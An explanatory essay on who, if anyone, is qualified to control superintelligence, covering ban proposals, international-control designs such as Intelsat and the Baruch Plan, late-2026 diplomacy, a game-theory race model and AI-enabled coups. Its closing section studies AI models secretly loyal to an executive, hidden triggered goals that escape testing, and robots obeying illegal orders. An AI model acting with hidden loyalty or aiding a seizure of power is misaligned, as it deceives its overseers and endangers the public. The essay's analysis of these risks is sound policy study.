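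Polls showing that the public wants limits don't settle who has the right to set them. An elected president has a better claim than a chief executive, but people in other countries did not vote for that president and would also live with the result. Scher and colleagues warn that control of a superintelligence might rest with "perhaps 1-10 individuals". One could object that states often affect foreigners, for example by burning coal, and no one concludes that they may not act at all. Whether superintelligence is different depends mainly on how large and permanent its effects would be.

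Companies vary widely in competence. In a Future of Life Institute scorecard from December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI earned A's and B's for information sharing, risk assessment and governance. Axios reported a widening gap between the top three companies and the rest. Meta and xAI offered no evidence that they invest more than minimally in safety research, and the Chinese developers published no safety framework. Scoring better than Meta does not show that a company could manage a superintelligence, and no institution has managed anything closely similar.

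The developers largely agree with their critics about competition. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in a 2026 paper for Anthropic that without global coordination, companies and governments will make hard decisions about safety under competitive and geopolitical pressure. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic in its coverage of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation who said that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors.

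Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause is the clearest example, since the company cited its competitors' behaviour as a reason. But companies sometimes show restraint even though competition discourages it. Anthropic also refused to drop its two limits for the Pentagon, and later delayed training its next model without a law requiring it to.

### The proposals for a ban

The best-known proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on building superintelligence at least until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Its web page listed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the same petition run by another campaign group. Early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative commentator Steve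 Bannon, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser.

The text does not say who would enforce the prohibition. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and only requires adequate safety measures, so some signatories may want much weaker restrictions than MIRI does.

MIRI has written the most detailed plan. Yudkowsky and Soares offered an annotated treaty alongside their book, and said on the companion website that they were "not policymakers" and were only illustrating what a treaty could contain (If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*). The later version by Scher and colleagues is an agreement between the United States and China that other countries would join. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes fifteen articles, which work as follows:

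- **Training.** Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that a computer performs. Training above 10²² would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
- **Chips.** Countries would move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities.
- **Research.** Governments would restrict work on more efficient training methods and on more capable general-purpose AI.
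- **Enforcement.** Members could impose sanctions on a country that tried to build superintelligence. As a last resort they could carry out targeted cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved.

The agreement would stop almost all frontier training but let people keep using existing models. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with more than ten times as much computing as the agreement would allow.

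The restrictions on research are there because training keeps getting more efficient. Scher and colleagues estimate that each year developers need about a third as much computing to reach the same level of ability. After a little over four years, they could match a model at the 10²⁴ limit with a hundredth of the computing, which is too little to trigger monitoring. If governments limited only computing, the limit would soon fail, and they would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers.

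Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, called for an international ban on superintelligence in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026. Miotti, who co-wrote an earlier plan, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), argued that governments could monitor a ban because the industry is so concentrated. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Satellites can also see large data centres. Miotti wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and work with other countries on sanctions and export controls against anyone who tries to build it.

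Pope Leo XIV shares several of these worries but draws a different conclusion. Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, told AI experts in October that a reliable system is more valuable than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately predict or control. The Future of Life Institute co-sponsored the meeting, according to the Associated Press article *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race*. Leo said people must be ready to reject some uses of AI, but the ban he urged was on lethal autonomous weapons. He thought the most urgent need was probably for international institutions that could put known ethical principles into practice. His argument that the world should build the institutions it lacks is compatible with a ban on superintelligence but does not require one.

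### Someone may build it anyway

Opponents of a ban say that if careful developers stop, careless ones will continue. Some developers give this as their reason for taking part. Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he thought it would happen without him.

The argument is a prediction that an unqualified developer will act, not evidence that anyone is qualified. Scher and colleagues agree that this will happen if only some countries stop. In 2025 they estimated that an American halt might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint halt by the United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years. They therefore want a global agreement.

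Such an agreement depends on whether governments believe superintelligence can be controlled. A government that thinks nobody can control it has nothing to gain by building it first, but one that trusts its own ability to do so may see a decisive military advantage and cheat. MIRI admits that neither the US nor China was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, and proposes starting with smaller steps, such as the two governments telling each other about major training runs in advance.

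Miotti replies that people were equally pessimistic about limiting nuclear weapons, and that nobody has used one in war since 1945. But India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested nuclear weapons after the main treaty against their spread took effect in 1970, and the world survived because those countries did not use them. If a single superintelligence could kill everyone, a treaty would have to stop anyone from building even one.

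Delay also makes an effective ban harder. MIRI thought its plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025. By its own estimate of progress, developers a year later could do as much with the permitted computing as they could previously have done with three times that amount, so the limit would have to fall to about a third of its original level to have the same effect.

### The least bad steward

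"Qualified" can be comparative. If both pilots on an aircraft collapse, the best-qualified person to land it may be a passenger who has flown small planes. By the same reasoning, a steward of superintelligence with serious faults may be good enough if every alternative is worse.

Passengers on a plane without a pilot need someone to land it, but humanity may not have to build superintelligence. If development can be halted, superintelligence under the least bad steward must be better than no superintelligence, which is a harder test than being better than it would be under a competitor. Otherwise, the only choice left is between stewards. So someone who thinks a ban would fail has good reason to prefer a careful company or a democratic government, even while accepting that neither is fully qualified.

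This reply is effective against the claims about legitimacy and competence, because both come in degrees, but less effective against the claim about control. A careful developer might reduce the risk of losing control from, say, 20% to 10%, which would matter a great deal. But if nobody can align a superintelligence with current methods, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, choosing the most careful developer would make almost no difference.

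### Who would enforce a ban

Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the policy analyst Dean Ball criticised the Statement on Superintelligence. Ball argued that a real prohibition would need a global organisation with "essentially unchecked power", and that this would be worse than no prohibition. If he is right, people who think no institution can be trusted with superintelligence would still have to trust one to enforce the ban.

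Tegmark replied that campaigners rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to carry out. Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, thinks there are options between a race and a world government, and that the public can oppose superintelligence before anyone has settled the details.

MIRI's draft addresses Ball's worry by dividing the power. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would act only by unanimous agreement, so the two rivals would check each other. Members would also use their own intelligence agencies to look for cheating. Stopping a project also takes less skill than directing it, because an inspector can count chips and measure electricity use without knowing how to align an AI.

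Dividing power this way means that if China or the United States broke the agreement, it could veto the council's response. Other members could still take protective action by themselves, including military action, and the council would then review whether the force had been necessary. Few governments would risk such action against a nuclear power. The draft would therefore work better against a small country than against either of the two countries most likely to build superintelligence.

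Enforcing the limits on research would also take more judgement than counting chips. Officials would have to decide which ideas bring superintelligence closer, and would interview and monitor the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do such work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers. They think the current path is more dangerous, because it could leave a handful of people permanently in control of a superintelligence.

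### The cost of waiting

A ban would also delay the benefits of superintelligence. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. For a rough calculation, an optimist might assume that superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, that building it now carries a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that a halt would remove that risk completely. Building it now would then cause 800 million expected deaths, equal to a little over 13 years of ordinary mortality. On those assumptions, a five-year halt is clearly worthwhile, but a halt of several decades, which MIRI considers possible, is not.

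If superintelligence would prevent only one death in ten, the halt could last more than 130 years before its harm exceeded its benefit. If the halt removed only half the risk, both periods would be half as long. Counting future generations strengthens the case for waiting, since extinction would prevent them from existing and a delay would not. The objection therefore limits how long a halt can reasonably last, but it doesn't show that developers should continue now.

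Supporters of a ban also say that people can have most of the benefits without superintelligence. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre describes artificial general intelligence as combining high ability, generality and autonomy. Developers could build systems that lack one of these, such as a very capable but narrow medical tool, or a general assistant under constant human oversight. MIRI's draft explicitly permits medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation.

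This reply is only partly convincing. Some of the most impressive recent results, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, came from general models trained far beyond the proposed limit. People could keep using models that existed when the ban began, but developers could not train better ones. MIRI concedes that its agreement would mean giving up beneficial abilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

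### A claim to power

Critics on the right and left suspect that warnings about superintelligence serve the people who make them. The Dossier makes this charge against several signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement. It also notes that Miotti has proposed an international consortium that would run the world's only project to build artificial general intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody is qualified to control superintelligence. It favors models with published weights because they spread abilities widely.

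In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025), who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, accuses company leaders of presenting themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians" to win investment, light regulation and authority over the technology. He says talk of future catastrophe also draws attention away from present harms, such as the automated surveillance of warehouse workers.

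O'Sullivan's criticism applies better to developers who warn about superintelligence while building it than to people who want everyone to stop. Hinton and Bengio do not run frontier companies, and MIRI does not ask to build superintelligence itself. But MIRI does want governments to have power over people who have done nothing dangerous. Under its proposal, a university laboratory with more than about $500,000 of chips would have to put them under supervision. Campaigners can argue that governments need this power.

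The case for publishing weights, like the case for the ban, depends on whether anyone can control superintelligence. If AI remains a tool that does what its users want, publishing weights would help prevent a few people from dominating the rest, though it would also help criminals. If nobody can control superintelligence, publishing the means to build it would let many more people cause a catastrophe.

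### Nobody yet, or nobody ever

The claim about control holds up best against these objections if it is limited to present methods. The objections include no working method of control, and the developers' own staff doubt that they have one. Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty that everyone would die goes beyond the evidence.

The claim about competition also holds, though in a weaker form. Competition has weakened developers' promises, but laws or treaties that bind every competitor could reduce the pressure, so it is more a reason for common rules than for rejecting every steward. The claim about competence holds only in the sense that nobody has yet proved their ability, and some institutions are clearly better than others.

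The claim about legitimacy is the least useful for choosing a policy, because nobody has a mandate from all of humanity either to build superintelligence or to prohibit it. Supporters of a ban can answer that a later generation could lift a ban, but extinction would be permanent. That is a good reason to prefer waiting if the risk of extinction is real, which depends on whether superintelligence can be controlled.

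All four claims describe conditions that could change. Researchers could learn to align powerful systems, voters could approve a project, institutions could improve and states could agree on rules. The claims therefore support the conclusion that nobody is qualified yet, which is also the position in most of the proposals. Signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence want a prohibition until two conditions are met, and the preamble of Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty is about preventing superintelligence "under present conditions".

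The principle behind Senator Sanders's permanent ban, that nobody should ever build superintelligence, needs a further argument. Its supporters could argue that controlling a far superior mind is impossible in principle, or that no person or group should hold such power even if they could control it. Nobody has proved the first claim, which is technical. The second is a moral judgement that better alignment research could not settle.

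The two positions lead to different policies:

| | Nobody yet | Nobody ever |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the ban | Until set conditions are met | Permanent |
| Alignment research | Essential, because it could end the ban | Useful only for weaker systems |
| Chips and data centres | Governments monitor them | Governments could dismantle many of them |
| Main weakness | Someone must judge when it is safe | The ban must hold forever as computing gets cheaper |

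Scher and colleagues say that a country could break out of their agreement quickly because it would still have its chips and data centres. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, leaving time to intervene. MIRI accepts the faster breakout to keep existing AI in use and make the agreement politically easier.

Ball said he would have stayed silent if the statement had ruled out superintelligence forever. He worried about the words "until proven safe" because he could not see how research would continue in practice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, was surprised because he had thought the condition was a compromise meant to win over people like Ball. Ball's concern is valid, because scientists cannot easily show that a method works on powerful systems if nobody may build them.

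MIRI would let the agreement's technical body test new models in secure conditions and approve some training for safety research. Its conditions for ending the halt include a multi-year record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus that the methods work. Any fundamental change to the agreement would need the consent of every member of the Executive Council, so the United States and China would both have to agree that the world was ready to end the halt.

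## The case for international control

A treaty to ban superintelligence requires governments to cooperate only in preventing it. Supporters of international control want governments to control the technology together, either by building it in a shared project or by inspecting whoever builds it.

Supporters of international control argue that superintelligence would affect people everywhere, yet Brazilians and Indians have no more say in the White House than in OpenAI's boardroom. If the US government took over the companies, people in those countries would still be unable to remove whoever was in charge. A joint international project would give at least some people outside the US a vote.

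Shared control could also reduce the pressure to race. Countries race partly because each fears what another would do with a decisive lead. If they owned the same project, could see its work and shared the gains, they would have less to fear, and the project could pause for safety tests without giving anyone else the lead. But this works only if the countries most likely to race are members. A project limited to the United States and its allies could end the race among American companies, but China would still have strong reasons to race.

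Both arguments favour wide membership, but a small group of friendly countries can reach agreement faster. The main proposals resolve this conflict in different ways.

### Four designs

In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar recommend Intelsat as a model for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI). The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites. Members invested money, voted roughly in proportion to their use of the system, and hired private companies to build the satellites. MacAskill and Hadshar think Intelsat adds something to the Manhattan Project and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as models for AGI, because they expect people to use AGI mostly for commercial purposes rather than military or scientific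 ones. They do not claim that it is clearly a better model than either.

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other advanced AI development and share the consortium's benefits. Companies could still build narrow AI. The proposal does not address how to persuade governments to accept the ban.

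Others take CERN as their model. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, however much it pays. CERN does no military work and publishes its results. That openness would suit joint research on AI safety, but not a project that has to keep its models' weights secret.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a fourth model. Its inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and its board of 35 countries can report violators to the UN Security Council. A similar agency for AI would inspect data centres and training runs while companies continued to build AI models. Rival states could join more easily because they would not have to share their technology, but they would still be competing.

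| Design | Who builds advanced AI | Who decides | Who can block a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Companies under contract to a joint organisation | Members, by share | The largest member, or enough of the others together |
| Multinational consortium | Only the consortium | Member states | Depends on its voting rules |
| CERN | A shared laboratory, alongside others | Members, with one vote each | Half of the members on most matters |
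| IAEA | Companies and states, under inspection | A board of states | On sanctions, any permanent member of the Security Council |

### How Intelsat voted

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and could have built a global system alone. It chose a joint system because this would bring prestige in its contest with the Soviet Union, and because the likely alternative was a network owned by the telephone company AT&T that would serve mainly rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to hold the American share and manage the system. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. In 1964 they signed an interim agreement with the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia that created Intelsat, which achieved global coverage in 1969.

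The treaty, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave the United States 61 of the first 100 votes. Britain had 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2. Twelve smaller European members shared the other 9.9. Most decisions needed only a majority, so the United States could make them alone. For 14 important matters, including the type of satellite, budgets and large contracts, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5, which meant 73.5 votes when the United States held 61.

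Suppose the United States had proposed a type of satellite that every European member opposed:

- With Canada, Australia and Japan in favour, the proposal would have had 69.5 votes, four too few.
- If France had changed sides, it would have passed with 75.6. Britain or West Germany could have broken the deadlock in the same way.
- If the Europeans had stayed united for 60 days, the required margin would have fallen from 12.5 to 8.5. The proposal would then have passed with exactly the 69.5 votes it already had.

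The Europeans could therefore delay this decision but not stop it. On matters without the 60-day rule, such as the price of using the satellites, they could block a proposal permanently if they voted together. The United States could block anything, because the other members had only 39 votes combined. The treaty also limited later members to 17% of the votes, which guaranteed that the American share would stay just above half.

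In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. In return for its early control, the United States had to promise to renegotiate. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and took the management away from COMSAT.

### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill turned the model into a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he describes as work in progress. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important in supplying advanced chips. Members would hire one or more existing AI companies to build AGI and would agree not to train the most powerful models outside the project without its approval.

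The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries that follow the rules, including non-members, and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions, such as which values to train into a model and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

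Any four founders, or the United States alone, could block a major decision. The non-founding countries could not do so even together, because they would hold at most 33% of the shares, just under the third needed. The founders have less than a tenth of the world's population. MacAskill admits that this arrangement is "unrepresentative and unjust" but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get any real international say over AGI.

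The requirement for the founders' consent matters more than the two-thirds vote. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If only voting shares counted, and no country had yet bought any of the 23%, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%, enough to win a two-thirds vote alone. The draft treaty at the end of MacAskill's note leaves out the founders' consent, probably by accident. Without it, the allies might have no check on the United States in the early years.

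MacAskill thinks the United States might accept his plan because allies could share the cost, supply talented researchers and guarantee it a supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips. He concedes that many such threats seem unlikely today, but thinks they would become more plausible if governments believed AI was about to improve itself very quickly. However, governments would also have the least time to negotiate then.

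### The Baruch Plan

Governments have once before considered giving an international body a monopoly on a dangerous technology. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes this history in detail. In March 1946 a group of experts that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the design of the first atomic bombs, drew up a plan for the US State Department. They thought inspections alone could not prevent cheating, so they wanted a UN authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every nuclear plant that could serve a weapons programme. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would have a decisive advantage if the system collapsed.

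President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch left mining to private industry and demanded swift punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto on atomic matters. Under his plan, the Soviet Union would have to let outsiders survey its uranium at the start, while the United States would keep its bombs until a later stage.

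Five days after Baruch's speech in June, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All countries would destroy their atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, and the veto would remain. At the end of December the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council.

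The two governments disagreed about much more than the veto. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and saw little reason to trade it away. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Baruch's emphasis on the veto was also misplaced. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond, even by going to war, whatever happened in the Security Council.

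Zaidi and Dafoe think that better negotiators would probably have failed too. Any sequence of steps would have given one side an early advantage. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet secrets that Stalin thought essential to his country's security. This is only one case, and historians know less about Soviet decisions than American ones, but both problems would arise in any agreement between the United States and China.

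AI would be harder to control than nuclear technology in some ways. In 1946 governments owned nuclear technology, whereas private companies now build AI in many places. Once a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, more warheads add little to its security, but AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops mattering. But the United States and China know far more about each other than Washington and Moscow did in 1946, and their interests are less directly opposed.

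When the IAEA was founded in 1957, three countries already had nuclear weapons, and its powers were much weaker than those of the authority Baruch had proposed. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post that applies this history to superintelligence, suggests that targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. That favours an inspectorate over a joint project, though an inspectorate could come too late if several countries had already built superintelligence.

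### Diplomacy in late 2026

No government is negotiating a shared project. The talks in late 2026 concerned incidents, military use and common safety standards.

In September Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and did not want to share its work, because it led China by at least a year.

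They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to work together against AI's safety risks and ensure it "always remains under human control", in the words of the Chinese state media report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

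That principle resembles the limit on autonomous weapons that the Pentagon refused to accept from Anthropic. Bessent did not define a major action or explain how either country would check the other. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, a move China opposed. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the summit produced no major breakthrough.

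The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made the most ambitious proposal on 30 November. He told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He cited a letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute reported "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

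Burnham wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester Compact" when Britain hosts its summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
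4. AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

These principles would leave development with the companies, so the compact would be closer to an inspectorate than to Intelsat. Burnham consulted Amodei and Hassabis two days before he spoke. Hassabis had already called Amodei's September plan to slow development "the right path forward" and proposed a standards body for the industry, according to NDTV's *Governments Should Listen* (2026). He was supporting common standards, since Burnham had not yet proposed his compact.

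The United States is the compact's biggest obstacle. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He could still sign general principles, since he signed the voluntary White House accord the same month, but nothing he has said suggests he would accept foreign inspectors in American laboratories.

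### Could it work?

Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes a June report in which Anthropic says training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Anyone who kept training in secret while others paused could take the lead. Goldstein thinks governments could enforce a pause only by monitoring the supply of chips.

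A joint project would reduce this problem among its members, because their staff could work inside it. Inspectors would still have to look for secret projects elsewhere. A ban on all outside projects would make their job simpler, since they would only have to find large training runs, not judge whether they were safe.

Anthropic notes in its report that the checks for earlier arms control treaties took decades to build. Intelsat was set up much faster, but the United States was negotiating with allies that had no alternative. It also postponed the hardest questions by signing an interim agreement first.

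Postponing a permanent agreement is riskier with AI. MacAskill's draft would allow interim rules to last until five years after AGI is developed, or until 2045 if that came sooner. European governments could accept a weak position in 1964 because they expected to bargain from a stronger one later. If AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, the important decisions could all come during the interim period, and a promise to renegotiate would be worth little.

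A veto makes a project safer when members are deciding whether to release a model, because the model stays unreleased if they cannot agree. It makes the project less safe when members have to act against a violation. MacAskill's draft treats both release and enforcement as major decisions, so the rule that lets allies stop a dangerous release would also let the United States protect itself from punishment.

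He would put kill switches in the project's data centres and give the leaders of every founding country access to them. He does not say whether one country could use them alone. If so, any founder could shut down the project over an unrelated quarrel. If all the founders had to agree, the switches would be useless against the United States, which would host half of the data centres.

MacAskill prefers a coalition of democracies, partly because he thinks their leaders are less likely to want a dictatorship and would insist on checks on one another. He would invite China to join later, without a founder's powers, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. Non-members that stopped training frontier models would get a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

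China would have to trust a project that the United States mostly controlled, much as Baruch had asked Stalin to. Goldstein doubts that China would cooperate even on a pause, and thinks its interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to reduce the American lead. He wrote that before the two presidents' autumn meetings, which produced some cooperation but no limit on development. An inspectorate could include China on more equal terms without having to give it access to American models.

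A successful joint project could become more powerful than any of its members and face no outside rival able to resist it. MacAskill lists this concentration of power among his main doubts about his own plan. He would encrypt the models' weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them without the consent of two-thirds. This would protect stored copies better than running ones, because a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to use them. A government that seized a working data centre might obtain the decrypted weights unless the hardware prevented it.

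The project might also soon face competition again. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) say that competitors might soon catch up with whoever builds AGI first, and that existing governments might cope. But MacAskill's project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, to get far enough ahead that it could slow down. A larger lead would leave outside countries less able to respond if the project's members abused their power.

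## Whether one project would be safer than several

Supporters of a national project or a shared international one expect a single developer to be more careful because it has nobody to race. They worry that developers in a race may skip precautions and lose control of their AI. Supporters of private development want several developers so that none can dominate the rest, since the people who run a lone project may use it to seize power.

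### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to study how competition affects safety. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

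A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a competitor's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity", or how much the teams dislike losing to each other. A team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a competitor's victory as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's abilities and one leads by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under s − D. It has two options:

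- It can overtake. Its AI then works with probability s − D, so this option is worth s − D.
- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability s, so this option is worth s(1 − e).

Overtaking is better when s − D > s(1 − e), or s > D/e, so the leader can raise its safety as far as D/e without provoking a challenge. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader chooses the smaller of 1 and D/e. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula for any number of teams, with D as the leader's advantage over the second-best team.

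If D is 0.2 and e is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. A more careful leader would lose the race. If its safety were 0.6, the other team could win with a safety of 0.4, for an expected payoff of 0.4 instead of the 0.3 it would get by letting the leader win. If D is 0.5, the leader can take every precaution, and the chance of disaster is zero.

In the model in "Racing to the Precipice", more teams make the race more dangerous because the second-best team is then likely to be closer to the leader. The model rates enmity, or how much each team minds a rival winning, from 0 to 1. If each team's ability is a random number between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. If enmity is 0.5, it is 42% with two teams and 67% with five.

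Knowing more about competitors also increases the danger. With two teams and e at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows either team's ability, and 67% if both teams know both abilities. An inspection regime that showed competitors how close they were could therefore make a race more dangerous unless it also limited what they could build.

Nobody can measure D or e for real companies, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model leaves out safety work that makes a product better, and it assumes any team can choose complete safety. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a careful winner could still cause a disaster. The model also counts only the first AI. If five projects each built a superintelligence, each with an independent 10% chance of losing control, the chance of at least one failure would be 41%. Counting later projects therefore strengthens the case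 for having only one.

### When merging stops paying

If the two teams merge, they have nobody to race and can take every precaution. But the model omits the chance that whoever runs the merged project uses it to seize power. If that chance is q, and a permanent seizure of power would be as bad as a disaster, merging is worthwhile only if q is smaller than the chance of disaster that merging removes, 1 − D/e.

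| Leader's advantage (D) | Chance of disaster in a race, e = 0.5 | Chance of disaster in a race, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |

Each percentage in the table is also the value of q at which merging stops being the better choice. With D at 0.2 and e at 0.5, merging is better if the chance of a seizure is below 60%. With D at 0.4, the limit is 20%, and with D at 0.5, any chance of a seizure makes merging the worse choice. These limits double for someone who thinks a seizure would be half as bad as a disaster, perhaps because people might recover from it.

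A single project and several competing ones each carry some risk of a disastrous accident and some risk that a project seizes power. Suppose that racing companies have a 60% chance of an accident and, if they avoid one, a 10% chance that one of them seizes power. They avoid both outcomes 36% of the time. A merged project with a 20% chance of an accident would be more likely to avoid both, as long as its chance of then seizing power was below 55%. If regulation cut the companies' chance of an accident to 30%, that limit would fall to about 21%. Merging is therefore most attractive to people who expect regulation of private companies to fail.

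### How a small group could seize power

A coup normally needs people willing to carry it out. Around 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, but even a small plot depends on other troops not intervening. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI able to outperform the best human experts would weaken this protection against coups in three ways.

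Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is openly loyal to them, and this might happen without any plot. During a crisis, a military might rush to buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. The robots might then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would refuse.

AI could also be secretly loyal to someone, most likely an executive at the company that makes it. Davidson and colleagues describe how this could spread:

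1. AI takes over most of a company's research, and the chief executive replaces human researchers with systems that follow the chief executive's orders.
2. The chief executive tells these systems to train a new model that appears to serve its customers but secretly serves the chief executive.
3. Each generation of models builds the same loyalty into the next.
4. The military buys robots or software that these models designed, and its tests miss the hidden loyalty.
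5. The chief executive orders the systems to take part in a coup.

Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until a signal triggers it. But Davidson and colleagues say this deception is still basic and easy to discover, and that creating it takes so much technical work that coworkers would probably notice. The danger grows as AI does more of that work, and Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code.

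The third danger is exclusive access. A few people with far better AI than everyone else could hack into military robots, build weapons in secret or get expert advice on removing the legal limits on their power. They could get that advice even if the military used no AI.

A single project would make all of this easier. If only one organisation understood the most advanced AI, no outsider would have the skill to look for hidden loyalties in its models. The armed forces would depend on one supplier, which would have no competitors pushing it to sell its best models. With several projects, the government could use one company's AI to check another's.

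Government ownership would not remove the risk of someone seizing power. In one of the paper's scenarios, the head of a US national project fears that the Pentagon will misuse superintelligence and makes all later models secretly loyal to himself. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the project head sends combat robots to surround the White House. The president could also seize power by using the project against Congress or political opponents.

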